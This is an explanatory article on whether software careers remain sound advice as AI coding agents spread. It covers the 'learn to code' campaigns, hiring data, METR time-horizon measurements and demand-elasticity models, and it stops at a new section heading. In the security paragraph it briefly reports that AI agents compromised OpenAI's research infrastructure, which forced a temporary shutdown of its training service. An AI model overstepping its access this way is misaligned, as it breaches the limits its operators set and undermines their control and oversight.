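# Are Software and Tech Careers Still Good Advice for Young People?

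## Why were young people told to go into technology?

The advice to "learn to code" spread through American companies, schools and politics from the early 2010s. Its supporters argued that young people who learned to program would find secure, well-paid work, most often as software developers (also called software engineers). Students took the advice in large numbers. The Computing Research Association, which collects data from about 200 American universities, counted more than 170,000 undergraduates majoring in computer science in 2024, over twice the number in 2014 (Singer, 2025, *Goodbye, $165,000 tech jobs. Student coders seek work at Chipotle*). Enrolment has since begun to fall, hiring of beginners has weakened, and AI now writes much of the code that beginners used to write.

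### From company campaign to national policy

Employers were among the first to encourage young people to go into technology. In 2012 Brad Smith, a senior Microsoft executive, opened a company campaign for more high school computing classes by describing what new graduates could earn. "Typically their starting salary is more than $100,000," he said, adding that they could also expect a $15,000 hiring bonus and stock worth $50,000. In a report that year, Microsoft warned that many computing jobs would stay empty. It compared 1.2 million expected openings for graduates in computing between 2010 and 2020 with about 40,000 new computer science graduates a year.

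Also in 2012, the entrepreneur and investor Hadi Partovi and his twin brother set out to make a video to interest students in programming. Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg appeared in it, and it drew ten million views in a week. The project became Code.org, a nonprofit that campaigns for computer science in every school. In December 2013 it ran the first Hour of Code, a set of free one-hour online tutorials, and about 20 million students took part, one in four American schoolchildren by the organisation's own count. Barack Obama promoted it in a video, according to PBS's *Hour of Code Hopes to Jumpstart Students' Computer Science Futures*. In January 2014, Partovi (2014), in *Testimony of Hadi Partovi*, told a congressional committee that employers had more than 580,000 open computing jobs.

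The federal government then began promoting computing too. In January 2016 Obama launched the White House's *Computer Science For All* (2016), a proposal to give states $4 billion to train teachers and expand computing classes, so that students would leave school "job-ready on day one". He called computer science "a basic skill", and the White House repeated the phrase in a *Fact Sheet* (2016) that September. Another *Fact Sheet* (2016), published in December, reported that technology jobs paid 50 per cent more than the private-sector average. Donald Trump directed federal money to computer science education in 2017.

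Adults who wanted to learn quickly could attend coding bootcamps, private schools that taught web programming in 10 to 19 weeks. The first opened in 2011. WGBH's *12 Weeks to a 6 Figure Job* (2014), a public-radio report, gives the price of one, Dev Bootcamp, as $12,200. The schools tended to claim that nine in ten graduates found jobs, at $75,000 to $110,000 a year, but outsiders had great difficulty checking this. Students usually arrived with savings and some college or work experience, and Dev Bootcamp chose them through something close to a job application, which would have raised placement rates regardless of how good the teaching was. Fortune (2017) gave an average starting salary of about $69,000, below the range the schools had advertised. The bootcamps expected 23,000 graduates that year, but some were already closing.

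Software developers also didn't need a licence, whereas doctors and lawyers have to pass an examination before practising. NCEES, which runs licensing examinations for American engineers, offered one in software from 2013 and dropped it after April 2019. It attracted 81 candidates in total.

### What the promises were worth

Young people were told that software jobs paid well, and they still do. The median American software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

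The promise of endless vacancies rested on worse evidence. The most popular claim, which the White House repeated, was that by 2020 there would be 1.4 million computing jobs and only 400,000 computer science graduates to fill them. *Claim of 1.4 million computer science jobs*, an analysis of official tables on a personal website, traces the two figures to different sources that were not comparable. The 1.4 million covered every opening over ten years, including those left by people retiring or changing occupation, and only about 759,000 were new jobs. The 400,000 was the number of graduates in 2010 multiplied by ten, but by 2015 colleges were awarding 50 per cent more degrees a year than in 2010. The comparison also assumed that only computer science graduates could do the work. *STEM labor shortages?*, a 2012 reply to Microsoft from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank,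 notes that only 41 per cent of software engineers held a computing degree in 2003. It also notes that pay for graduates in computing and mathematical jobs had risen by less than half a per cent a year since 2000, whereas a real shortage would have raised it sharply.

Yet computing jobs grew faster than forecast in the 2010s. Ron Hira's *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?* (2022), published in Issues in Science and Technology, compared the Bureau's projections for computing and mathematical jobs with actual growth. The Bureau underestimated growth for 2010 to 2020 by more than a factor of two. Its projection for 2000 to 2010, made at the height of the dot-com bubble, overestimated growth by more than a factor of three. So a student who chose computing in 2012 because of a faulty statistic probably did well, while one who trusted the official forecast in 2000 faced a bust. Hira also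 observed that the employers, universities and research agencies that lead the talk of shortages benefit from a larger supply of technical workers, while students rarely have anyone to represent them in the debate.

### What a software engineer does

Writing code is one stage of a longer job. Suppose a hospital wants to let patients move their appointments online. An engineer first has to find out what the hospital needs: who may cancel, how late, and what happens to the empty slot. The team then designs the program, deciding how it will fit with the existing records system and keep the data private. Someone writes the code, a colleague reads it and asks for changes (code review), and the team tests it on ordinary and unusual cases. After release, the engineers fix faults, apply security updates and change the program whenever the hospital changes its rules. In its profile, the Bureau lists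 much the same duties and says that writing code is "not their primary responsibility".

Estimates of how much of the week developers spend coding vary widely, mainly because researchers define coding differently. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and split the week into sixteen activities. Writing new features took about 11 per cent of it, slightly less than meetings and communication at 12 per cent. Debugging (finding and fixing errors) took 9 per cent, design 6 and code review 5. Only 8 per cent of the developers invited completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive at the time, so the exact shares should be treated with caution. Fortune (2024) reported a similar figure for Amazon, about an hour a day. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) gives a higher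 figure, 29 per cent, from only 21 developers. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two surveys at 16 per cent and a study that passes 60 per cent by counting debugging and the tidying of old code as coding. In another study it cites, researchers observed 78 professionals for 3,148 hours and found that they spent about 58 per cent of their time understanding programs. A tool that only writes new code can therefore save at most between a tenth and three tenths of the week, while one that also debugs and explains old code can help with much more of it.

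American statistics also separate software developers from computer programmers, though everyday speech does not. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* describes programmers as mainly turning developers' designs into working code and testing it. The two jobs overlap in some companies, but there were about 1.7 million developers in 2025 and only 121,200 programmers in 2024. A headline about vanishing "programmers" may therefore be about an occupation one fourteenth the size of the one most students have in mind.

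Around both sit other technology jobs, some of which involve little programming.

| Occupation | Main work | Median pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Designs, builds and maintains software | $135,980 |
| Computer network architect | Designs and sets up data networks | $134,050 |
| Information security analyst | Protects networks and systems | $129,180 |
| Database administrator or architect | Builds systems that store and secure data | $126,760 |
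| Data scientist | Draws findings from data | $120,230 |
| Software tester or quality assurance analyst | Plans and runs tests, reports faults | $104,300 |
| Computer programmer | Writes, modifies and tests code | $100,390 |
| Computer support specialist | Helps users and maintains networks | $62,890 |

Support work stands apart in pay and also in entry requirements, since it typically does not call for a bachelor's degree.

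### The hiring surge of 2020 to 2022

For about two years after the pandemic began, the advice looked better than ever. Advertisements for technology and mathematical jobs on the job-search site Indeed peaked in early 2022 at more than double their February 2020 level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025). Low interest rates were a large part of the reason. When rates are close to zero, investors put more money into young companies, which spend much of it on engineers. Gergely Orosz, in *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), calls 2021 and 2022 the hottest technology job market of all time and finds no other field in which vacancies rose and fell so far.

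The Federal Reserve then raised rates, and postings fell as steeply as they had risen. Postings for software developers dropped nearly 30 per cent between December 2021 and October 2022, the largest decline of any profession on Indeed (Fortune, 2022). Meta and Uber had announced hiring slowdowns and Netflix had announced layoffs before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. By July 2025 technology postings were 36 per cent below their February 2020 level, and Indeed Hiring Lab calculated that nearly half of the net decline from the peak came before ChatGPT's release. An American tax change that made companies spread the cost of software work over five years may also have reduced hiring, but Orosz notes that vacancies fell in Britain and France too, which the rule does not explain.

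Job postings don't measure employment, and Indeed misses some of them. Orosz found 663 Microsoft posts on the site when the company itself was listing more than 1,000 with "software" in them. Employment changed much less than postings did. The number of Americans in computing and mathematical occupations fell 2 per cent in 2024 but was still 19 per cent above its 2019 level. Most people who already had a job kept it, and the hiring freeze mainly affected those trying to enter the field or change jobs. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that developer postings rose almost 15 per cent between late February 2025 and June 2026 but were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles made up 71 per cent of the increase in the year to May 2026.

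### The AI tools and the vocabulary

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write short programs, but a developer had to copy the code across and check it. In 2023 companies could buy AI coding assistants for their whole staff. These tools work inside a developer's code editor, where they suggest the next lines and answer questions. Amazon introduced one that year at $19 a month per user. Coding agents followed in 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Code in late February. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the program, reads any error messages and tries again, with little supervision.

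Whether such tools threaten a job depends on how they affect the work around them. Economists call AI a substitute when it does a task instead of the worker, and a complement when it makes the rest of the worker's job more valuable. One tool can be both, since an agent that writes tests may replace the beginner who used to write them and raise the output of the senior engineer who checks the result. An occupation's AI exposure score measures how many of its tasks AI could do, or how much people already use AI in them, not how many jobs have been lost.

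Elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases of something rise when its price falls by one per cent. If software becomes 10 per cent cheaper and customers buy 20 per cent more of it, the elasticity is 2 and total spending rises 8 per cent. If they buy only 5 per cent more, the elasticity is 0.5 and spending falls 5.5 per cent.

A junior or entry-level job is one open to someone with about two years of experience or less. Much of what separates juniors from their seniors is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, such as knowing which part of an old billing system breaks when anyone changes it. Codified knowledge, such as the grammar of a programming language, is available in textbooks. Separations are workers leaving an employer by resignation, dismissal or retirement, and a company can shrink without dismissing anyone if it stops replacing workers who leave. Underemployment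 means graduates working in jobs that do not usually require a degree, and it can be high even when unemployment is low. Partovi's 2025 article *No, AI Isn't Killing Computer Science. It's Making It Essential* gives the example of art history graduates, of whom 3 per cent were unemployed but 47 per cent underemployed.

### Three decisions under one slogan

"Learn to code" conflates three decisions: whether to learn programming at all, whether to take a computing degree, and whether to aim for a job in software. The campaigners encouraged the confusion. In 2014 Partovi told Congress about the unfilled jobs, and in the same testimony he argued that doctors, lawyers and bankers needed to understand how an app works, which doesn't depend on software companies hiring.

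Learning to program takes the least time, perhaps one school course or some evenings. Steve Jobs argued for it in 1995 because it "teaches you how to think", and did not mention employment. In his 2025 article Partovi describes computer science as a liberal art and says that a single high-school course raises later earnings by 8 per cent, whatever field a student enters. He runs an organisation whose purpose is to promote the subject, so the figure needs support from a more independent source. Tarika Barrett, who heads the nonprofit Girls Who Code, defends the teaching of coding on similar grounds in *Kids Still Need to Learn to Code in the AI Era* (2025). She accepts that AI has cut entry-level technology jobs and writes that coding has "never been a golden ticket".

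A computing degree is a much larger commitment than learning to program, usually requiring four years and tuition, and it is only loosely tied to software jobs. Employers typically ask developers for a bachelor's degree, but one in engineering or mathematics will often do, and computing graduates can work in banking, health care or government. Aiming for a software job is a bet on how much employers will pay for that work over several decades. A biology student who takes an evening course in programming to analyse her own experiments has chosen neither a computing degree nor a software career. Falling vacancies for junior developers are a strong reason against aiming for the job, a weaker reason against the degree, and hardly a reason against her course.

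## How much of a software engineer's work can AI do?

Engineers' pay in the coming decades will depend partly on how much of their work AI can take over. In late 2026, coding agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They do worse on work that can't be checked automatically, such as deciding what a program should do or whether a design will last. Microsoft's developers reported spending only about a tenth of their week writing new features, so a student choosing a career also needs to know how much of the rest agents can do.

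### How a coding agent works

A coding agent combines a language model, which only produces text, with a program that runs the commands in that text. Suppose an engineer working on the hospital's booking system types, "Let patients cancel online up to 24 hours before an appointment, and free the slot." The model writes a command to search the code for files that deal with appointments, and the program runs the search and returns the results. The model opens the files that look most relevant and drafts a plan, which might include a new button, a rule comparing the current time with the appointment time, and a change to the booking records. It then edits the files.

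Next the agent runs the hospital's tests. If one fails, the agent sends the error message back to the model, gets a correction, and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost, and the engineer receives the proposed changes with a summary. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents working alone in this way for minutes or hours. One person can also run several agents at once.

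The loop depends on failures producing messages. If nobody has written a test for two patients booking the same slot at the same moment, the agent may finish without fixing that fault. Agents therefore work best on tasks that someone has described fully and can test.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the researchers defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it they fit a curve:

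log-odds of success = b × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the model has an even chance of success. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI runs, so an agent may finish in minutes a task that takes a person five hours.

In METR's latest results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising tenfold each year (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The earlier figures in the table are METR measurements reported in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) and in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher.

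| Model or date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| Best models in March 2025 | About 1 hour |
| OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | About 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Best public models in November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reran METR's calculations and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent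 under every variation, but that a systematic error in the task times for humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that large would put the 27-hour figure as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. The rise from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

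All these tasks come with full instructions, and most have an answer that a computer can check. The agent never has to ask a customer what they meant, and nobody has to maintain its code a year later. The people METR timed were also new to each task, and an engineer who had worked on a system for years would be quicker. METR has begun adding tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

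### Tests on real work

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. Agents receive the briefs from real projects, and evaluators compare their work with what a professional delivered for each. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Many of the projects are in fields such as product design, architecture and video animation, so the index is better evidence about paid work in general than about software.

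Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested six models on work that its staff really do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI has the most detailed figures on agents at work, covering tasks that its researchers gave them. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Even so, agents at OpenAI have an even chance of finishing tasks that would take a person about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

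The gap looks far wider in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where Naam (2026) requires 80 per cent success. His comparisons then imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, against nearly 27 hours from benchmark scores. But the 27 hours is extrapolated from another index, not measured by METR. Naam also acknowledges that some of the tasks employees hand over may be impossible, which would lower a human engineer's success rate too. His argument is more persuasive about reliability than about the exact ratio. If an agent succeeds only half the time, someone still has to check which tasks it completed correctly.

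### The share of code that AI writes

AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes, and the figures rose quickly. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. A year later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI was writing 90 per cent of his company's code.

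Some of the most striking numbers measure how much text AI agents generate or how long they run, not how much of an engineer's work they can do. The 99.8 per cent figure for OpenAI's employees in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) compares how much text they generate with Codex, the company's coding agent, and with ChatGPT. It doesn't count code that people typed. Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported that agents do three days' work for every day by a human researcher. The underlying number, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), is 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human labour, and an agent can run for a day and produce nothing useful.

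AI can write most of the code without doing most of the work. The Rundown AI reported that, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led only 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad request under human supervision, and Anthropic weighted tasks by how long they would take people. The estimate is rough because some of the ratings came from Claude. Yet it suggests that people were still running almost every project for months after Claude had started writing nearly all the code.

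Outside the laboratories the share was much lower, at least early in the year. METR (2026) estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code accounted for about 4 per cent of all commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the main site where developers store and share code. Other agents and assistants would add to that.

### Productivity trials

Before agents became common, several research teams ran randomised trials to test whether AI made developers faster. The largest body of evidence came from Cui and colleagues, who jointly analysed three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave a randomly chosen group access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Developers who used it completed about 26 per cent more changes, with a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points. Less experienced developers adopted it more often and gained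 more.

METR's 2025 trial had the opposite result. It recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on established open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve) and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks from those projects. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers had expected to save time. They knew their projects very well, so they had less to learn from the tools of early 2025, and they had to check and correct what the tools produced. The two results are compatible, since the trials studied different people and measured different things.

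METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero effect, but METR considers both results unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger.

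The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. All of these trials used tools older than the agents of late 2026, so their percentages are poor guides to how much engineers gain from AI now.

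### The job, part by part

**Requirements.** Agents do little of the work of finding out what to build. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share in August 2026, although every category had grown since January. Benchmarks measure little of this work because they start after someone has written the instructions. An agent could draft questions for the hospital's receptionists, but the managers would still have to decide whether a patient who cancels late loses the next appointment.

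**Design.** Agents can propose a structure for a program, but engineers still have to judge whether it suits the system around it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a finished AI model for its users. Inference code has to be fast as well as correct. OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' judgement. They sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those ideas to people, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

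AI has gone furthest in coding. On coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested. For a well-specified feature with good tests, such as the cancellation rule, an engineer can now hand over nearly all the typing and much of the debugging. Large or vague tasks need more steering. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

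**Review.** Code that passes its tests may still be unacceptable to the people who must maintain it. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real faults in such projects. The maintainers rejected about half, citing poor quality and broken conventions. OpenAI's researchers were still complaining of "AI slop" in the autumn of 2026. Agents can review code too, but when code is easier to write, people have more of it to review, and they need to understand each change well enough to decide whether to reject it.

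More capable AI can both strengthen and threaten security. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its own rules require tighter safeguards. A model that skilled could help engineers find weaknesses before attackers do. But the month before, OpenAI had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. Someone has to decide which systems an agent may access and monitor what it does there. In a hospital, that includes deciding whether it may see patients' records.

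**Operation.** Agents are well suited to keeping software running, because crashes and slow servers produce evidence they can use. Udinmwen reports a 79 per cent success rate for agents that checked on OpenAI's training runs, the long computations that produce new models. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the company's main support channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. Anthropic has described Claude diagnosing a broken data pipeline, repairing it, testing the repair and asking an engineer whether to put it into service.

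**Responsibility for failures.** That last question went to a person because the company, not Claude, would bear the consequences of a bad repair. OpenAI also leaves people to decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. If an update wipes out a day's appointments, the hospital needs someone to explain what happened, restore the records and answer to patients. Better coding scores do not remove this part of the job, which no benchmark measures. But software engineers need no licence, so the law rarely reserves the role for a qualified engineer, and a company could make one experienced person responsible for the output of many agents.

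## Does cheaper code mean more programming jobs or fewer?

When engineers get more done in a day, companies need fewer of them to build the same software, but the software also becomes cheaper and customers buy more of it. Employment rises if purchases grow faster than output per engineer, as they have in software for two decades. Whether that continues depends on how strongly demand responds to lower prices and on whether people or AI do the extra work. Beginners could have a harder time finding jobs even if the profession grows, because coding probably takes up more of their week than of a senior engineer's.

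### The employment formula

Suppose each engineer produces A times as much software as before, so that L engineers produce A × L units. If companies compete hard, the price of a unit falls to what it costs in labour, w/A, where w is the wage. Customers then buy an amount proportional to (w/A)^(−e), where e is the elasticity of demand. Setting production equal to purchases and solving for L gives, if wages hold:

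employment after ÷ employment before = A^(e − 1)

Higher productivity therefore creates jobs when e is above 1 and destroys them when e is below 1. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, derived the same rule for the cloth industry (Bessen, 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*). In this model, everything customers pay goes to wages, so the number of engineers rises and falls with total spending on software.

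Suppose coding takes up 40 per cent of engineers' time and AI makes it five times faster. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 68, with 60 for everything else and 8 for coding. Productivity rises 1.47 times (100 ÷ 68) and the price falls 32 per cent.

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Software sold | Engineers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 21% | Down 18% |
| 1 | Up 47% | No change |
| 1.5 | Up 78% | Up 21% |

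Faster AI would not change these results much. Even if coding took no time, employment would fall 23 per cent with e at 0.5, or rise 29 per cent with e at 1.5. The share of time that engineers spend coding matters more. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a range of 9 to 61 per cent. At 9 per cent, a fivefold speed-up would change employment by less than 4 per cent with either value of e. At 61 per cent, employment would fall 28 per cent with e at 0.5, or rise 40 per cent with e at 1.5.

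The formula assumes that prices fall in step with costs. If software companies did not cut their prices, customers would have no reason to buy more, and the companies could make the same software with 32 per cent fewer engineers. A lot of software is never sold, because most engineers work for companies outside the software industry that write it for their own use. Cheaper code creates jobs at those companies only if managers approve projects that used to cost too much.

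If AI makes software work easier to enter, the profession could grow while its pay falls. When ride-sharing apps made it easier to become a taxi driver, the number of drivers tripled and their pay fell about 20 per cent, according to *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

### Juniors and seniors

Now suppose, again only as an illustration, that coding is 70 per cent of a junior engineer's work and 25 per cent of a senior's. If coding becomes five times faster, work that took a junior 100 hours takes 44, and work that took a senior 100 hours takes 80. Output would then have to rise 127 per cent to keep junior jobs level, but only 25 per cent for senior jobs. If it rose 50 per cent, companies would need 34 per cent fewer junior hours and 20 per cent more senior hours.

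The elasticity needed to keep employment level also differs between juniors and seniors. If each group accounted for half the wage bill, the price of software would fall 38 per cent. Senior employment would then hold level with e at about 0.5, but junior employment only with e at about 1.7. With e at 1.2, senior jobs would rise 42 per cent and junior jobs would fall 22 per cent, so a forecast of growth for the profession would be correct, but a beginner who relied on it could still be out of work.

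This example assumes the division of labour stays the same. Companies could instead move juniors into testing or talking to customers, which would make the fall smaller, or use seniors' agents to do the rest of the juniors' work, which would make it larger.

### The argument that demand has no near limit

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal had increased Britain's consumption of it, because steam power became worth using in many more places. People who expect AI to create programming jobs often cite this "Jevons paradox". *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that this effect raises employment in an occupation only if demand for the product is elastic and the technology can't easily replace the human part of the work.

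Narayanan and Kapoor think software meets both. They contrast it with food. People eat a fairly fixed number of calories, so farm machinery destroyed farm jobs. The amount of software, however, has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on something like 100 million lines of code. Almost all office work could use more software. People already ask AI for small, single-use tools that would never have justified a programmer's time.

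Others who make the argument have a stake in it. In May 2026 GitLab, which sells tools to software teams, announced job cuts and predicted in the same announcement that demand would expand as the cost of software collapsed. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) also hopes demand will expand, but pointed out that GitLab's business depends on it and that the company's share price had halved in a year. OpenAI's chief economist called the paradox "just a downward sloping demand curve", in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*. But a downward slope isn't enough to create jobs. With e at 0.5, customers buy more software as its price falls, but companies still employ fewer engineers.

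Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, expects more software and fewer developers. He thinks companies lack good ideas rather than people to build them, and that restaurant owners, coaches and teachers will make much of the new software themselves. If he is right about the restaurant owners, demand for software could be very elastic while demand for engineers is not, and the formula counts only demand for what engineers build. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) recommends checking whether people keep using and maintaining what they make with AI, since a count of new projects could include many that they soon abandon.

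Narayanan and Kapoor reply that earlier programming languages, including COBOL and SQL, also raised hopes that anyone would be able to program. They think the obstacle has always been the judgement needed to make good decisions and answer for the result, not the syntax. They cite logged sessions with coding agents in which unsupervised changes introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of human-written ones. The developers had volunteered their logs, so the ratio may not be typical. Security weaknesses also matter much less in software for a café's rota than in software for a hospital's records.

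### Cloth, steel and bank clerks

The cotton industry had the kind of long boom that software optimists predict, but it ended. American textile workers became nearly thirty times as productive during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Bessen argues that people bought one set of clothes when cloth was expensive, then more clothes and eventually curtains as it became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had most of the cloth they wanted, so lower prices brought few extra sales and further gains in productivity cut jobs. Broadwoven fabric mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of the later losses.

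Bessen found the same pattern in steel and cars.

| Product | Elasticity early on | Elasticity later |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

At these elasticities, doubling productivity would have more than doubled cotton jobs in 1810 and nearly halved them in 1995. Bessen calls the estimates very rough. He also fitted a type of demand curve whose elasticity is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones, so its close fit to these industries does not prove that every market becomes saturated in the same way.

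The number of bank clerks stopped growing for a different reason. After cash machines arrived, the average American branch needed 13 clerks instead of 21, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened many more. According to 80,000 Hours, the total number of clerks rose for two decades and is now falling because online banking removes the need to visit a branch. Software jobs could stop growing either because customers have all the software they want or because AI takes over the rest of the work. A student choosing now may work until the 2070s. Textile jobs grew for more than a century and clerks' jobs for about twenty years, and workers in either industry would have found it hard to predict when the growth would end.

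### How elastic is demand for software?

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity for software directly. The best hint comes from Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*. Output per American developer grew 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output of software, adjusted for inflation, grew faster, at about 9.3 per cent a year. Bessen counts 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile gives a lower count, 1.7 million in 2025.)

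From 2003 to 2025, productivity grew about 4.2 per cent a year and output about 9.3 per cent. As a crude estimate, e would be about 2.2 (9.3 ÷ 4.2) if falling prices had caused all the growth in output. The true figure is probably lower, because economic growth, smartphones and cloud computing would have increased demand anyway. But e would be below 1 only if those other causes explained more than half of the growth in output. An elasticity somewhat above 1 is therefore a reasonable guess for the past two decades, though it may already be falling.

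Some recent evidence is less encouraging. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Federal Reserve economists finding that developer employment is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If the elasticity of demand, e, were above 1 and demand responded at once, AI should have sped up growth.

The other evidence is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which compared over 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers a year earlier who had not adopted the tools. Developers who used all three of autocomplete, coding agents that work alongside them and coding agents that work alone saved 180 per cent more changes to their code and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but released only 30 per cent more software. If releases are the right measure of output, A is 1.3, and employment would fall 12 per cent with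 e at 0.5 or rise 14 per cent with e at 1.5.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps found almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Either way, the result is evidence against unlimited demand for consumer apps, a market where users' attention is scarce and many products were free before AI. The data leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which is what most engineers work on.

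Even OpenAI has described developers' prospects in different ways. In April, Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reported that the company's researchers placed software developers among the 12 per cent of jobs that could grow because of AI. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) listed tutors and financial advisers as examples of jobs that could grow, but put developers among the 24 per cent likely to be reorganised.

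### When AI takes the new work too

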